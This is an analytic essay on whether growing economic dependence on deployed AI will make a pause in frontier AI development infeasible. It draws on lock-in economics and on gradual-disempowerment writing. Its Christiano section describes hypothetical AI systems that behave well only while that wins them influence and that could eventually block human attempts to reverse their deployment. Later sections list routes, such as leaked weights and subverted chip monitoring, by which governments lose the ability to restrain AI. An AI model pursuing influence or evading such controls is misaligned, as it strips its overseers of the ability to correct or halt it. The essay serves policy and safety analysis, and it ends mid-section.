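# Economic dependence on deployed AI as an obstacle to pausing AI development

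## The argument, and how technologies become hard to abandon

Economic dependence on AI is the reliance of firms, public services and infrastructure on AI systems they already use. Many people in AI safety take seriously the proposal that developers should stop building more capable AI, or that governments should make them stop, if the technology proves dangerous. Stopping may be harder the more an economy depends on AI.

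The worry is that if AI improves gradually, people will build it into their work while it is still fairly weak and harmless. Convincing evidence of serious danger, if it comes at all, will come later, from stronger systems. By then firms will have reorganized around AI and let older ways of working lapse, and governments will rely on it for services and tax revenue. The economic cost of halting therefore rises over the same years in which the case for halting gets stronger. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because each adopter only has to do what is profitable.

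Gradual takeoff means that AI goes from its present abilities to far beyond human level over years, with many usable systems along the way. If this took only weeks, nobody would have time to become dependent on the systems in between, and the argument would not apply. The term describes only the pace of capability and does not imply that harm would also be gradual, as it is in the scenarios of accumulating damage and fading human influence that *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reviews.

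A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers build a model by training it, and running the finished model for users is called inference. A frontier pause is a halt to training more capable models, with existing models left in use. A slowdown, or pacing, is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which developers make models more capable, short of a halt. A rollback is the withdrawal of AI systems already in use. People who call for "pausing AI" often don't say which of these they want, though the difference would affect users immediately. A clinic that uses today's models to schedule patients could keep doing so under a frontier pause but not after a rollback.

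### Collingridge's dilemma

The argument is older than today's AI systems. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, society can still change it but does not know enough about its harms to justify the effort. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

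Collingridge's standard illustration was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, changing the design and use of cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in gasoline or the effects on social life. Today those effects are well known, but changing the car would mean changing many other things too.

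The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes late knowledge of a technology's effects to more than a lack of foresight. An early technology can still change form, and its effects appear only as people turn it into products, deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Deployment at scale produces both the evidence of those effects and entrenchment, the state in which people have built so much around a technology that it is hard to change or remove. This tightens the dilemma, because a society that waits to learn more loses some of its freedom to act on what it learns.

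Collingridge attributed entrenchment mainly to interdependence. Once other technologies have adapted to a given one, changing it means changing them too. Genus and Stirling point out that he also named obstacles that later writers tend to forget. Competition between firms or nations narrows the options, because rivals all try to get ahead on the same path and stop looking at others. Experts whose work serves the established technology shield it from criticism. In energy planning, he found what he called the hedging circle, in which suppliers build generously in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand then grows much as the planners had assumed.

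Collingridge responded to the dilemma by asking how to keep a technology correctable after people have adopted it. Most other attempts to escape the dilemma aim at better prediction, which he thought hopeless. On his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake costs little and they can undo it at little expense. He called the cost of applying the remedy the "control cost". Where nobody can know that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice was wrong. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones. His cautionary cases, which included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, shared long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialized infrastructure. Such systems can be cheap to run at scale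 but very expensive if the decision to build them was a mistake.

Croy objects that correctability costs money and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it. Future mistakes might be trivial, which would make the flexibility a waste, and a less flexible course may be more reasonable when time is short, as in Croy's example of the search for a cure for AIDS. He concludes that some ability to predict is indispensable, that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that developers should include at least some correctable options among those they pursue.

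This seems right, and it fits AI better than the 1908 example does. Researchers named the dangers they fear from advanced AI long before any system could have caused them, but they don't agree on how likely those dangers are. Collingridge's dilemma still applies in a weaker form, in which early warnings exist but are too contested to support an expensive decision.

### A model of lock-in

Collingridge described entrenchment through cases, and economists working in the same years supplied a mechanism. They call an outcome path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present merits. They call a choice locked in when it persists because the switching cost is greater than what any one user would gain by switching. Switching cost is whatever a user must spend or lose to move to another technology or supplier.

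The best-known model is W. Brian Arthur's. He published its standard form in 1989, but most of it is already in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outmoded one. Adopters arrive one at a time, each when his old equipment wears out. Each chooses the technology that gives him the higher return at that moment, and keeps it. Half of the adopters, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. The two types arrive in random order, like a series of coin tosses.

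What drives the model is increasing returns, meaning that a technology pays more the more people have already adopted it. One source is learning, since experience in use leads to better versions. Another is compatibility, as when a railway gains from using the same track width as its neighbors. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, adapts Arthur's payoffs into small numbers, in which every ten earlier adopters of a technology add 1 to what it pays the next one:

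| Earlier adopters of the chosen technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-type choosing A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| R-type choosing B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| S-type choosing A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| S-type choosing B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

At the start, each type follows its taste. Suppose chance brings more R-types early on, so that A has 30 adopters and B has 15. The next S-type would get 11 points from A and 11.5 from B, so he still picks B. Once A has 40 adopters and B still has 15, an S-type would get 12 points from A and 11.5 from B, so he picks A against his own taste. S-types switch to A when its lead passes 20 adopters, which is the strength of their preference for B (2 points) divided by what each extra adopter adds (0.1 points). R-types switch to B in the same way if B gets more than 20 ahead.

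From then on everyone picks the leader, and each new adopter widens the lead. Before one technology breaks away, the gap between them follows a random walk that is certain to cross one of the two limits eventually. With these numbers, this takes about 440 adoptions on average. An observer who knew every payoff in the table could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

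The model also quantifies how delay makes changing course more expensive. When A's lead is 21, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 per head brings the next S-type back to B. When the lead is 100, an S-type needs more than 8 and an R-type more than 12. Arthur concludes that once the market has tipped, small subsidies to the excluded technology will not bring it back.

The winner also doesn't have to be the better technology. In a variant that Puffert also reproduces, A is worth 10 to everyone at first and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3. B would be worth more than A once each had over 30 adopters, and at 90 adopters it would be worth 31 to A's 19. But the first adopter chooses A because it is worth more at the start, which makes A more attractive to the next adopter, and no one ever adopts B.

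Not every technology becomes locked in, because lock-in requires benefits that keep rising with use. When returns diminish, early adoption pushes later adopters toward alternatives. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites fill up, so the next adopter chooses another source. Arthur also notes that two technologies can continue to share a market if the gains from adoption level off.

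### Keyboards, institutions and fossil fuels

The most famous example of the idea comes from the economic historian Paul David's 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard. As Puffert summarizes it, the designers arranged the keys partly to stop an early typewriter mechanism from jamming. That mechanism soon disappeared, but typing schools had first taught touch-typing on QWERTY machines. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could hire typists trained on them, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices used it. A rival layout that August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s never came into wide use.

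David named three conditions that together produce this sort of persistence: the parts of a system must fit one another, use of a common technique must bring increasing returns, and investments in equipment or trained people must be hard to reverse. Railways show why the fit between parts matters. No track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century is still running, yet more than half of the world's lines now use the gauge that George Stephenson took over from a coal tramway near Newcastle. The gauge has lasted because new wagons have to fit the existing track and new track has to fit the existing wagons.

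Political scientists took up the same reasoning. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, limits the term path dependence to processes in which leaving a path becomes harder over time. He illustrates them with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first few draws largely settle the final mix, so the timing of an event can matter as much as the event itself.

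Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to such processes. Much political action succeeds only if others act the same way. Formal institutions resist change, often by design. Those who gain power can use it to write rules that increase their power. Political results are so ambiguous that a mistaken course may go unrecognized for a long time. These mechanisms can operate without a superior product or a market. A group that profits from a technology gains strength as the technology grows, and can become strong enough to block its regulation.

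Energy combines the economic and political strands. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argues that industrial economies have become locked into fossil fuels because technologies and governing institutions developed together and reinforced each other. He calls this combination a techno-institutional complex and argues that it slows the spread of carbon-saving technologies even where they have apparent environmental and economic advantages. Seto, Davis and colleagues, in *Carbon Lock-In*, add that energy is unusually prone to entrenchment because its infrastructure is so expensive and lasts so long. In a follow-up article, Unruh (2002) suggests that escape may require forces from outside the system. Of the standard examples, energy is the closest to the argument about AI, because widespread knowledge of the harm was not enough to displace the technology.

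### Whether lock-in is a mistake

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that this literature conflates three situations. In first-degree path dependence, a past choice lasts at no loss to anyone, like the side on which a person parts his hair. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known better at the time, so it is regrettable but not a market failure. In third-degree path dependence, people knew of a feasible alternative that was better after counting all costs, and still did not take it. Only this third kind involves an error that someone could have corrected, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that it is at all common.

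They make the point with Arthur's own numbers, using the variant in which B overtakes A after 30 adopters and assuming that everyone's payoff depends on how many people end up using the technology. If adopters know the payoff table and expect a large market, they will all choose B from the start. If they do not know it but somebody else does, that person can buy the rights to B, sell it below cost to the early adopters and recover the money later. The market can settle on A by mistake only if adopters do not know the payoffs and every potential entrepreneur misses the chance to profit. If nobody knows that B is better, it is hard to call A a mistake.

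They were also skeptical about the well-known cases. VHS beat Betamax, which many people remember as the better video format, but VHS cassettes held more tape, and buyers wanted to record whole films and football games. Puffert reports that they showed in an earlier paper that the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard's dramatic superiority came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman put it nearer 10 percent. Their claim that retraining would cost more than it gained appears to hold with either figure.

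Puffert defends path dependence by replying that people usually have poor foresight about a new technology, so cases in which nobody could have known better are the interesting ones and no reason to dismiss the theory. He also offers a case that comes close to meeting the critics' own standard. British railways hauled coal in very small wagons until the mid-twentieth century. According to research by the historian Scott that Puffert cites, switching to larger wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and returned about 24 percent a year to society as a whole. The railways kept the small wagons partly because the savings would come only once most of them had been replaced, and partly because the law entitled collieries that owned wagons to high compensation. Larger wagons came after the state nationalized the railways and the coal mines. Puffert concedes that the example is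 not conclusive, since Scott did not examine what changing the law would have cost.

The other answer matters more for AI. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, grants that people will rarely stay in a bad situation if leaving it is worth the full cost, but he asks where that cost came from. Suppose that leaving would cost 100 and bring a gain of 80. Staying is then sensible, and by the critics' test nothing has gone wrong. Yet a different decision at the outset might have avoided most of that 100. David adds that the losses are likely to be largest where a technology is deeply embedded in many activities across the economy, and that they are hard to see there because one would have to imagine the whole economy having developed differently.

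David's advice to governments is therefore modest. He wants them to delay irreversible commitments until more is known, and to spend money on finding out, rather than pick winners. His argument relies on option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. He accepts that the present generation goes without some benefits while it waits.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, because they ask about different times. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether a change is worth making now, given everything already built. That is the right question for a government that has just received an alarming report about AI. David asks whether people could have kept the change from becoming so expensive, which is a question for the years before the report arrives.

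The critics' confidence in entrepreneurs is also less justified when the issue is danger. The owner of a better technology can recover early losses from later customers, but nobody can charge for preventing an accident, least of all to people outside the market. Liebowitz and Margolis list missing markets and effects on people not yet born among the reasons others give for expecting markets to fail, but their examples are products whose costs and benefits fall on the buyers.

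### Doing without a technology

The argument about AI differs from these accounts of lock-in, which concern a choice between rival technologies. Arthur's adopter "cannot afford to be without working machinery", so he always takes exactly one unit and chooses only between A and B. The switching cost is the difference between the two technologies' returns. A driver locked into gasoline instead of steam still has a car, and even escaping carbon lock-in means replacing one source of energy with another. A rollback of AI would take away the technology itself, and a frontier pause would withhold the next model from every supplier's customers.

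Suppose the R-type agent in Arthur's example can also continue with the old method, which is worth 6 to him. The first adopter of A gets 10, so he would lose 4 by going back. Someone who adopts after 90 others gets 19 and would lose 13. The loss has more than tripled even without a rival technology, but the whole increase comes from real improvement in A. Now suppose the old method is worth only 2 by this time, because its suppliers have closed and its skilled workers have retired as people abandoned it. Going back would now mean losing 17. The additional loss of 4 benefits nobody, and someone could have prevented it by keeping the old method in working order.

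Much of the disagreement over AI is about how much of the rising cost of stopping is lost benefit and how much is decay of the alternatives. If nearly all of it is lost benefit, people are simply attached to something good, and talk of lock-in is misleading. Collingridge's remedy applies if a large share is decay of the alternatives, and it can usefully begin before any warning arrives.

The distinction between pausing and rolling back matters here too. In Arthur's model, a technology's design is fixed when an adopter buys it, so a halt to later improvements would not hurt existing users. AI differs in that many customers rent it as a service and expect it to get better. Still, the model is roughly right for AI, because dependence on systems in daily use makes a rollback harder directly but makes a frontier pause harder mostly in indirect ways. Investors may have paid for data centers because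 they expected stronger models, and firms that have grown rich on current models can afford to lobby. Arthur deliberately leaves expectations and strategic maneuvering out of his model, so Pierson's account of politics and Collingridge's remarks on competition are better guides to them.

Other parts of the theory carry over with little change. Components that must fit together, irreversible investments and coordination problems all make a technology hard to remove, whether or not a rival is available. David describes people who keep doing one thing although they would all be happier doing another, because none of them gains by switching alone. Firms or countries that would accept a pause only if the others joined could be in that position. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's idea to people who delegate work to AI. In this model, where norms and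 communication are lacking, reliance that makes sense for each user leads to poorer standards of knowledge for all. The paper is theoretical and covers checking AI's work rather than pauses, but it shows how a group can become stuck even when no products are competing.

The best-known parts of Arthur's work, the accidental early lead, the tipping point and the inferior winner, do not carry over to dependence on AI as such. They explain why one supplier or design might prevail over another. Customers who can switch AI companies in an afternoon are not locked in to any one company, but they may still be unable to work without AI.

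AI also may not show increasing returns indefinitely. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios of AI risk include only the feedback that reinforces a trend and omit the feedback that restrains it, especially organized public resistance. In Arthur's terms, resistance would work like diminishing returns, with each new deployment making the next one less welcome. Jedlička supports this with historical analogies but doesn't estimate how strong the effect would be, and also lists lock-in among the forces likely to be at work. Still, the argument that stopping becomes steadily harder assumes that reliance on AI will grow faster than opposition to it.

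## The view that deployment closes the window for a pause

The argument that reliance on AI will make a pause too damaging to the economy grew out of a broader worry that people could lose control of AI without any single moment of revolt. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, described this worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). The essay is about a world where researchers fail to make AI systems aligned, which in his usage means trying to do what people want, and people deploy them anyway. It doesn't discuss a pause, but it contains most of the later argument.

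In the first half of the essay, companies, police forces and legislatures rely more and more on systems that pursue measurable results, such as profits or low reported crime. For a while people do get richer. The measures slowly stop reflecting what people cared about, but informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and most people may never agree that something is. If a country slows down sharply, it falls behind economically and militarily.

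In the second half, some AI systems seek influence for themselves and behave well as long as good behavior gets it for them. People understand the danger in general but can't tell how large it is, and precautions are expensive, so they may not respond until they see a clear "warning shot". A society that is good at stopping small failures may never have a medium-sized one to serve as that warning. Eventually people depend on AI so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together, and reducing that dependence would also be very expensive.

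In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano explained why people would find it hard to take back work they had delegated to AI systems. If nothing else does the work as efficiently, opting out becomes a hard coordination problem. People may also be unsure whether things are going badly until the systems run so much of the world, including most militaries that matter, that the systems could prevent a reversal.

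In the comments under his essay, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought the last period in which anyone could still act might look quite brief from outside, but the argument depends on a gradual takeoff. In the interview, he guessed that AI would go from doubling human productivity to making human labor obsolete in one to five years. Dependence would start building before then, but at the short end of that range there would be little time to rebuild hospitals or power grids around AI.

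### Handovers that make sense one at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if each AI system does what its operator asks. Economies, states and cultures have served human needs partly because they could not run without people. Governments need workers to tax and soldiers to recruit, and companies need customers with wages. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve human needs weakens.

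Each handover to AI makes sense to whoever makes it. A company that insists on strict human oversight loses business to a rival whose AI decides faster, and a government that relies on human officials and soldiers loses ground to one that does not. Individuals who avoid AI are cut off as more of culture and conversation passes through it. The effect most relevant to a pause is what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so the human alternative begins to decay before AI can fully replace it.

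Kulveit and colleagues argue that although the state can restrain the economy, and culture can restrain the state, these systems can just as easily influence each other in harmful ways. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion, and then grow further. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits to pay an income to citizens who have lost their wages, those citizens can buy food, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

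Kulveit and colleagues come closest to the question of a pause when they discuss limits on AI. Such limits usually give up something valuable, and "the more value they sacrifice, the greater the incentive to circumvent them". Countries that accept the loss may end up weaker than those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, although they think people can still intervene.

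The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with them and goes further. He thinks that stopping deployment would take far more coordination, and far more intrusive rules, than preventing the systems from being developed. He also says that humanity would run out of ways to escape before people died. On this view, a government that waited for visible harm would act too late.

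An essay in *Takeover Not Required*, a single-author series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the plainest account of why deployed AI becomes harder to remove. MIRI is a nonprofit whose main aim is to persuade humanity to stop before it builds AI too powerful to control. The essay gives the example of a hospital that adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. Removing the AI would then look like killing 100 patients a week rather than returning to last year's normal. The essay argues that "the anticipated cost of unplugging the current best system only rises with each generation". Meanwhile, reasonable-sounding experts will always argue that one more step is safe.

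The essay's historical example is weaker. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. The episode shows how dependent Americans already were on electricity, but it is weak evidence of what they would have given up to avoid a disaster. The hospital example also describes a rollback rather than a pause in frontier development.

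### Barnett's fifteen pathways

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI by the time they want to. He starts from a plan in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and verify one another's compliance. The plan is a frontier pause, since people could keep using existing models, which Barnett thinks are not catastrophically dangerous.

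He then lists fifteen pathways by which this option could disappear, in four groups, and rates how reversible each one is:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new paradigms and longer running of models | Training spread over many small clusters; failed research restrictions | |
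| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can act autonomously | | |
| Political feasibility | | Societal dependence and public support; geopolitical changes | AI company influence; refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

Dependence on AI is one of the fifteen. Barnett expects the most visible downsides of restraint to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, although he thinks the risks of continuing would probably outweigh them. People may also like AI, or believe promises about what the next models will do, though job losses and misuse could turn them against it.

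The pathways in the first column of the table involve knowledge and software, and nobody can reliably take back either. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Even a developer that deleted every copy could not prove to a rival country that it had done so.

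Better algorithms are just as hard to undo. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a training run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 400 in five years, with the same chips and running time. At the high end, it would take about 28 in two years. Inspectors can enforce a limit on giant data centers, but they would then have to enforce it on much smaller clusters too.

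Barnett doesn't explain each rating separately, but the difference between "difficult" and "almost impossible" appears to be whether governments could still pause if they were willing to. On this reading, economic dependence makes governments less willing to pause, though one that is frightened enough can still accept the economic losses. The technical pathways make governments less able to pause, because they can't make people forget a method or recall a leaked model.

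The two problems also make each other worse. A frontier pause is relatively cheap only because existing AI stays in use. If countries don't trust the methods for telling training from ordinary use, they may have to switch the chips off and let inspectors check, which Barnett notes would also end the economic benefits. If someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, governments have to control who runs it and on what hardware, down to small clusters. In both cases the pause starts to turn into a rollback, and the economy loses AI it depends on. The second case is a near-term concern because the definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that can substantially help to develop directly harmful ones.

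### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets out the whole argument formally. Combined, their claims come to this:

1. AI improves over several years, and the systems along the way are useful.
2. Firms, governments and individuals gain by adopting them, and those who hold back lose ground to those who don't.
3. Adoption is hard to undo, because alternatives decay and the people who profit from AI gain power to defend it. The cost of halting therefore rises.
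4. Evidence of catastrophic danger stays ambiguous until late, so the perceived danger rises more slowly than the cost.
5. A halt happens only if the perceived chance of disaster, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of halting.
6. So even if a halt is worth its cost early on, it stops being so before the danger is clear, and nobody halts.

An invented example shows how much the argument depends on the fourth premise. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and the cost of halting grows from 2 units to 90 over eight years. In one version no clear warning ever arrives, and in the other a serious accident in year 5 changes people's minds.

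| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of halting | 2 | 6 | 15 | 40 | 90 |
| No clear warning: perceived chance of disaster | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| No clear warning: chance times harm | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Accident in year 5: perceived chance of disaster | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| Accident in year 5: chance times harm | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 200 |

In both versions, a halt would be worth its cost in year 0, though governments would still have to agree on one. By year 2 it would no longer be worth it, and without a clear warning the gap between cost and benefit keeps widening. A halt becomes steadily less likely even though people become more worried, from 0.3 percent to 4 percent.

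That conclusion does not hold in the version with the accident. The cost of halting rises exactly as it does without the accident, but the perceived danger comes to exceed it, and by year 6 a halt is worth more than twice its cost. Rising dependence therefore raises the perceived risk needed to justify a halt, from just over 0.2 percent in year 0 to more than 9 percent in year 8, but does not close the window by itself. The two versions are identical through year 4, so nobody living through those years could tell which one they were in.

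The example leaves out two complications. First, dependence may raise the harm of a disaster as well as the cost of a halt, because a failure does more damage when hospitals, banks and armies all rely on the same systems. If the harm had grown to 2,500 units by year 8, a 4 percent chance of disaster would be enough to justify halting. Second, people may be judging the danger correctly. If the chance in year 8 really is 4 percent and the harm really is 1,000 units, continuing is the right decision by this test. Continuing is therefore a mistake only if the danger is greater than it looks.

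### The objection that people will resist

In August 2026, Jedlička criticized gradual scenarios for leaving out public resistance. The criticism is aimed largely at Kulveit and colleagues, who say little about how people interpret what is happening and organize against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. Fear of very powerful AI could itself cause a political rupture before the technology arrives.

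In the example, resistance could make a halt politically easier or raise the perceived danger, and either would keep the window open longer. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a compatible point about the third premise in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, arguing that delegating work to AI does not by itself show that people have lost control for good, because they may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

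Defenders can answer the charge of vagueness with more specific mechanisms. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the loss of human skill. In the model, people relearn a skill more slowly the less of it they have left, so a society that has lost nearly all of it recovers very slowly even after the AI is gone. The loss becomes irreversible in the model once AI ability passes a critical level. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an early stage in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone, even if the AI-assisted work drifts away from human values. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that warnings might come late because people who lose income can fund fewer of the independent media outlets, think tanks and universities that would examine the problem.

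These proposals make the third and fourth premises more concrete, but they are models and conjectures, and the first also supports the opposing view. In its model, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves 92 percent more human capability than doing nothing, when AI ability is set at 0.9. If something similar holds in practice, a modest requirement could prevent much of the decay. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping points as an open research question.

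The better answer to Jedlička is that people who resist AI may want something other than a halt. Workers who fear for their jobs can win protected roles, compensation or limits on AI in their own industry, and the leading companies can grant all of these while training the next model. Jedlička also expects the people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a powerful "AI-loyalist" bloc, which is close to the third premise. A country that has stayed independent of AI can't stop development in one that hasn't, so national divergence helps less than it might seem to.

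A revolt could also come too late. Jedlička grants that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out. A revolt at that point might still force AI out of offices and government departments, but it could not recover model weights that had already spread.

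## The view that dependence pays for safety work

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI, including many at the companies that build frontier models, think wide use makes a catastrophe less likely. They argue that paying customers fund safety research and demand reliable systems, and that everyday use reveals faults while they are still small. Each new generation of models also gives researchers something more realistic to study. If they are right, people learn to control AI as the economy comes to depend on it.

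### Revenue and compute

Research on frontier models takes so much computing power that few universities or charities can afford it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Companies with customers can use their revenue to pay for this. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Even a small share of budgets this size is a lot of money. Six percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing power for research and development would have been about $300 million.

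In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it divides its compute. In the most recent figures published for the company, about 6 percent of research and development compute went to safety research in one week of July 2026, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The share was about 12 percent for the part of that work based on AI. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because they leave out work that improves safety and capability together, and the compute that runs its safety filters. It also says the share of compute understates the effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training.

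Those caveats are fair, but there is little other evidence on the balance. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated staffing and concluded that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Counting published papers can't settle the matter either. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which attempted such a count in January 2026, noted that the leading companies rarely publish work that makes frontier models more capable.

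The share looks low compared with earlier pledges and proposals. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is large.

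The bigger difficulty is that the same revenue pays for capability research. On Anthropic's figures, each unit of compute for safety research came with almost 16 units for other research and development, or about 7 on the narrower count. That ratio doesn't refute the funding argument, which depends on how much people know about safety by the time a dangerous model arrives. But if extra revenue doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the dangerous model arrives in half the time, with the same amount of safety research done and half as long for lawmakers to prepare. Extra revenue makes a safe outcome more likely only if the share going to safety rises, or if safety research gains more from money than capability research does.

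Capability research has gained a lot from AI tools. Anthropic's safety policy defines acceleration as dramatic when AI's help makes overall progress about twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. The company said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, based on an investigation by METR, the evaluation organization where Cotra works. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan. Safety researchers can use the same tools, but nobody has shown that the tools help them more than they help capability researchers.

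Customers also compete with safety researchers for chips. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and notes that the company says demand has historically exceeded capacity. In Gan's model, a company puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety. The company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that time. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over those months, and the company uses the freed compute for safety with an emphasis on the early months, the chance falls to 51 percent. If the assumed chance is 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent.

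The model's probabilities are only as good as its assumptions, but it can also be used to compare taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Gan measures both options by the services customers would lose. By this measure, capability research becomes the better source once it uses more than about 64 percent of total compute. In one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that company, more safety research would not require more customers, since taking the compute from capability research would reduce customers' services least.

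### What customers will pay for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and what businesses want to buy, because businesses value trust and reliability. A firm that lets an AI agent manage its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions, stay within its permissions and admit mistakes, and alignment researchers want the same. An insurer that covers the firm's losses has a reason to charge more if the agent is unreliable.

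Wide use also leads to lawsuits, because more people can claim that a product harmed them. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. The attorneys general followed the template of New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

This pressure works best on failures that people notice and that a company can afford to pay for. A customer can see that an agent has deleted the wrong files, but can't easily distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only while this serves its purposes, the kind Christiano worried about. Insurers and courts have a related problem with very large disasters. If the damage would already bankrupt a company, the threat of owing even more adds little deterrence.

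Customers sometimes want the same trait that causes the danger. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI observes that the persistence that makes models useful for working alone over long periods also gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. Customers who pay for that persistence are therefore also paying for some of the risk.

A company can choose to care about more than its customers do. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty doesn't specify how much profit to give up. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI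 safety paradox* that industry insiders told Axios the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Customer demand will probably produce agents that follow instructions in ordinary work, but it gives much less reason to expect protection against a rare failure that no customer has seen.

### Faults found in use

OpenAI releases systems in stages, watches what happens and applies the lessons to the next release, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* presents this as treating safety as a science, since nobody can predict every problem from theory.

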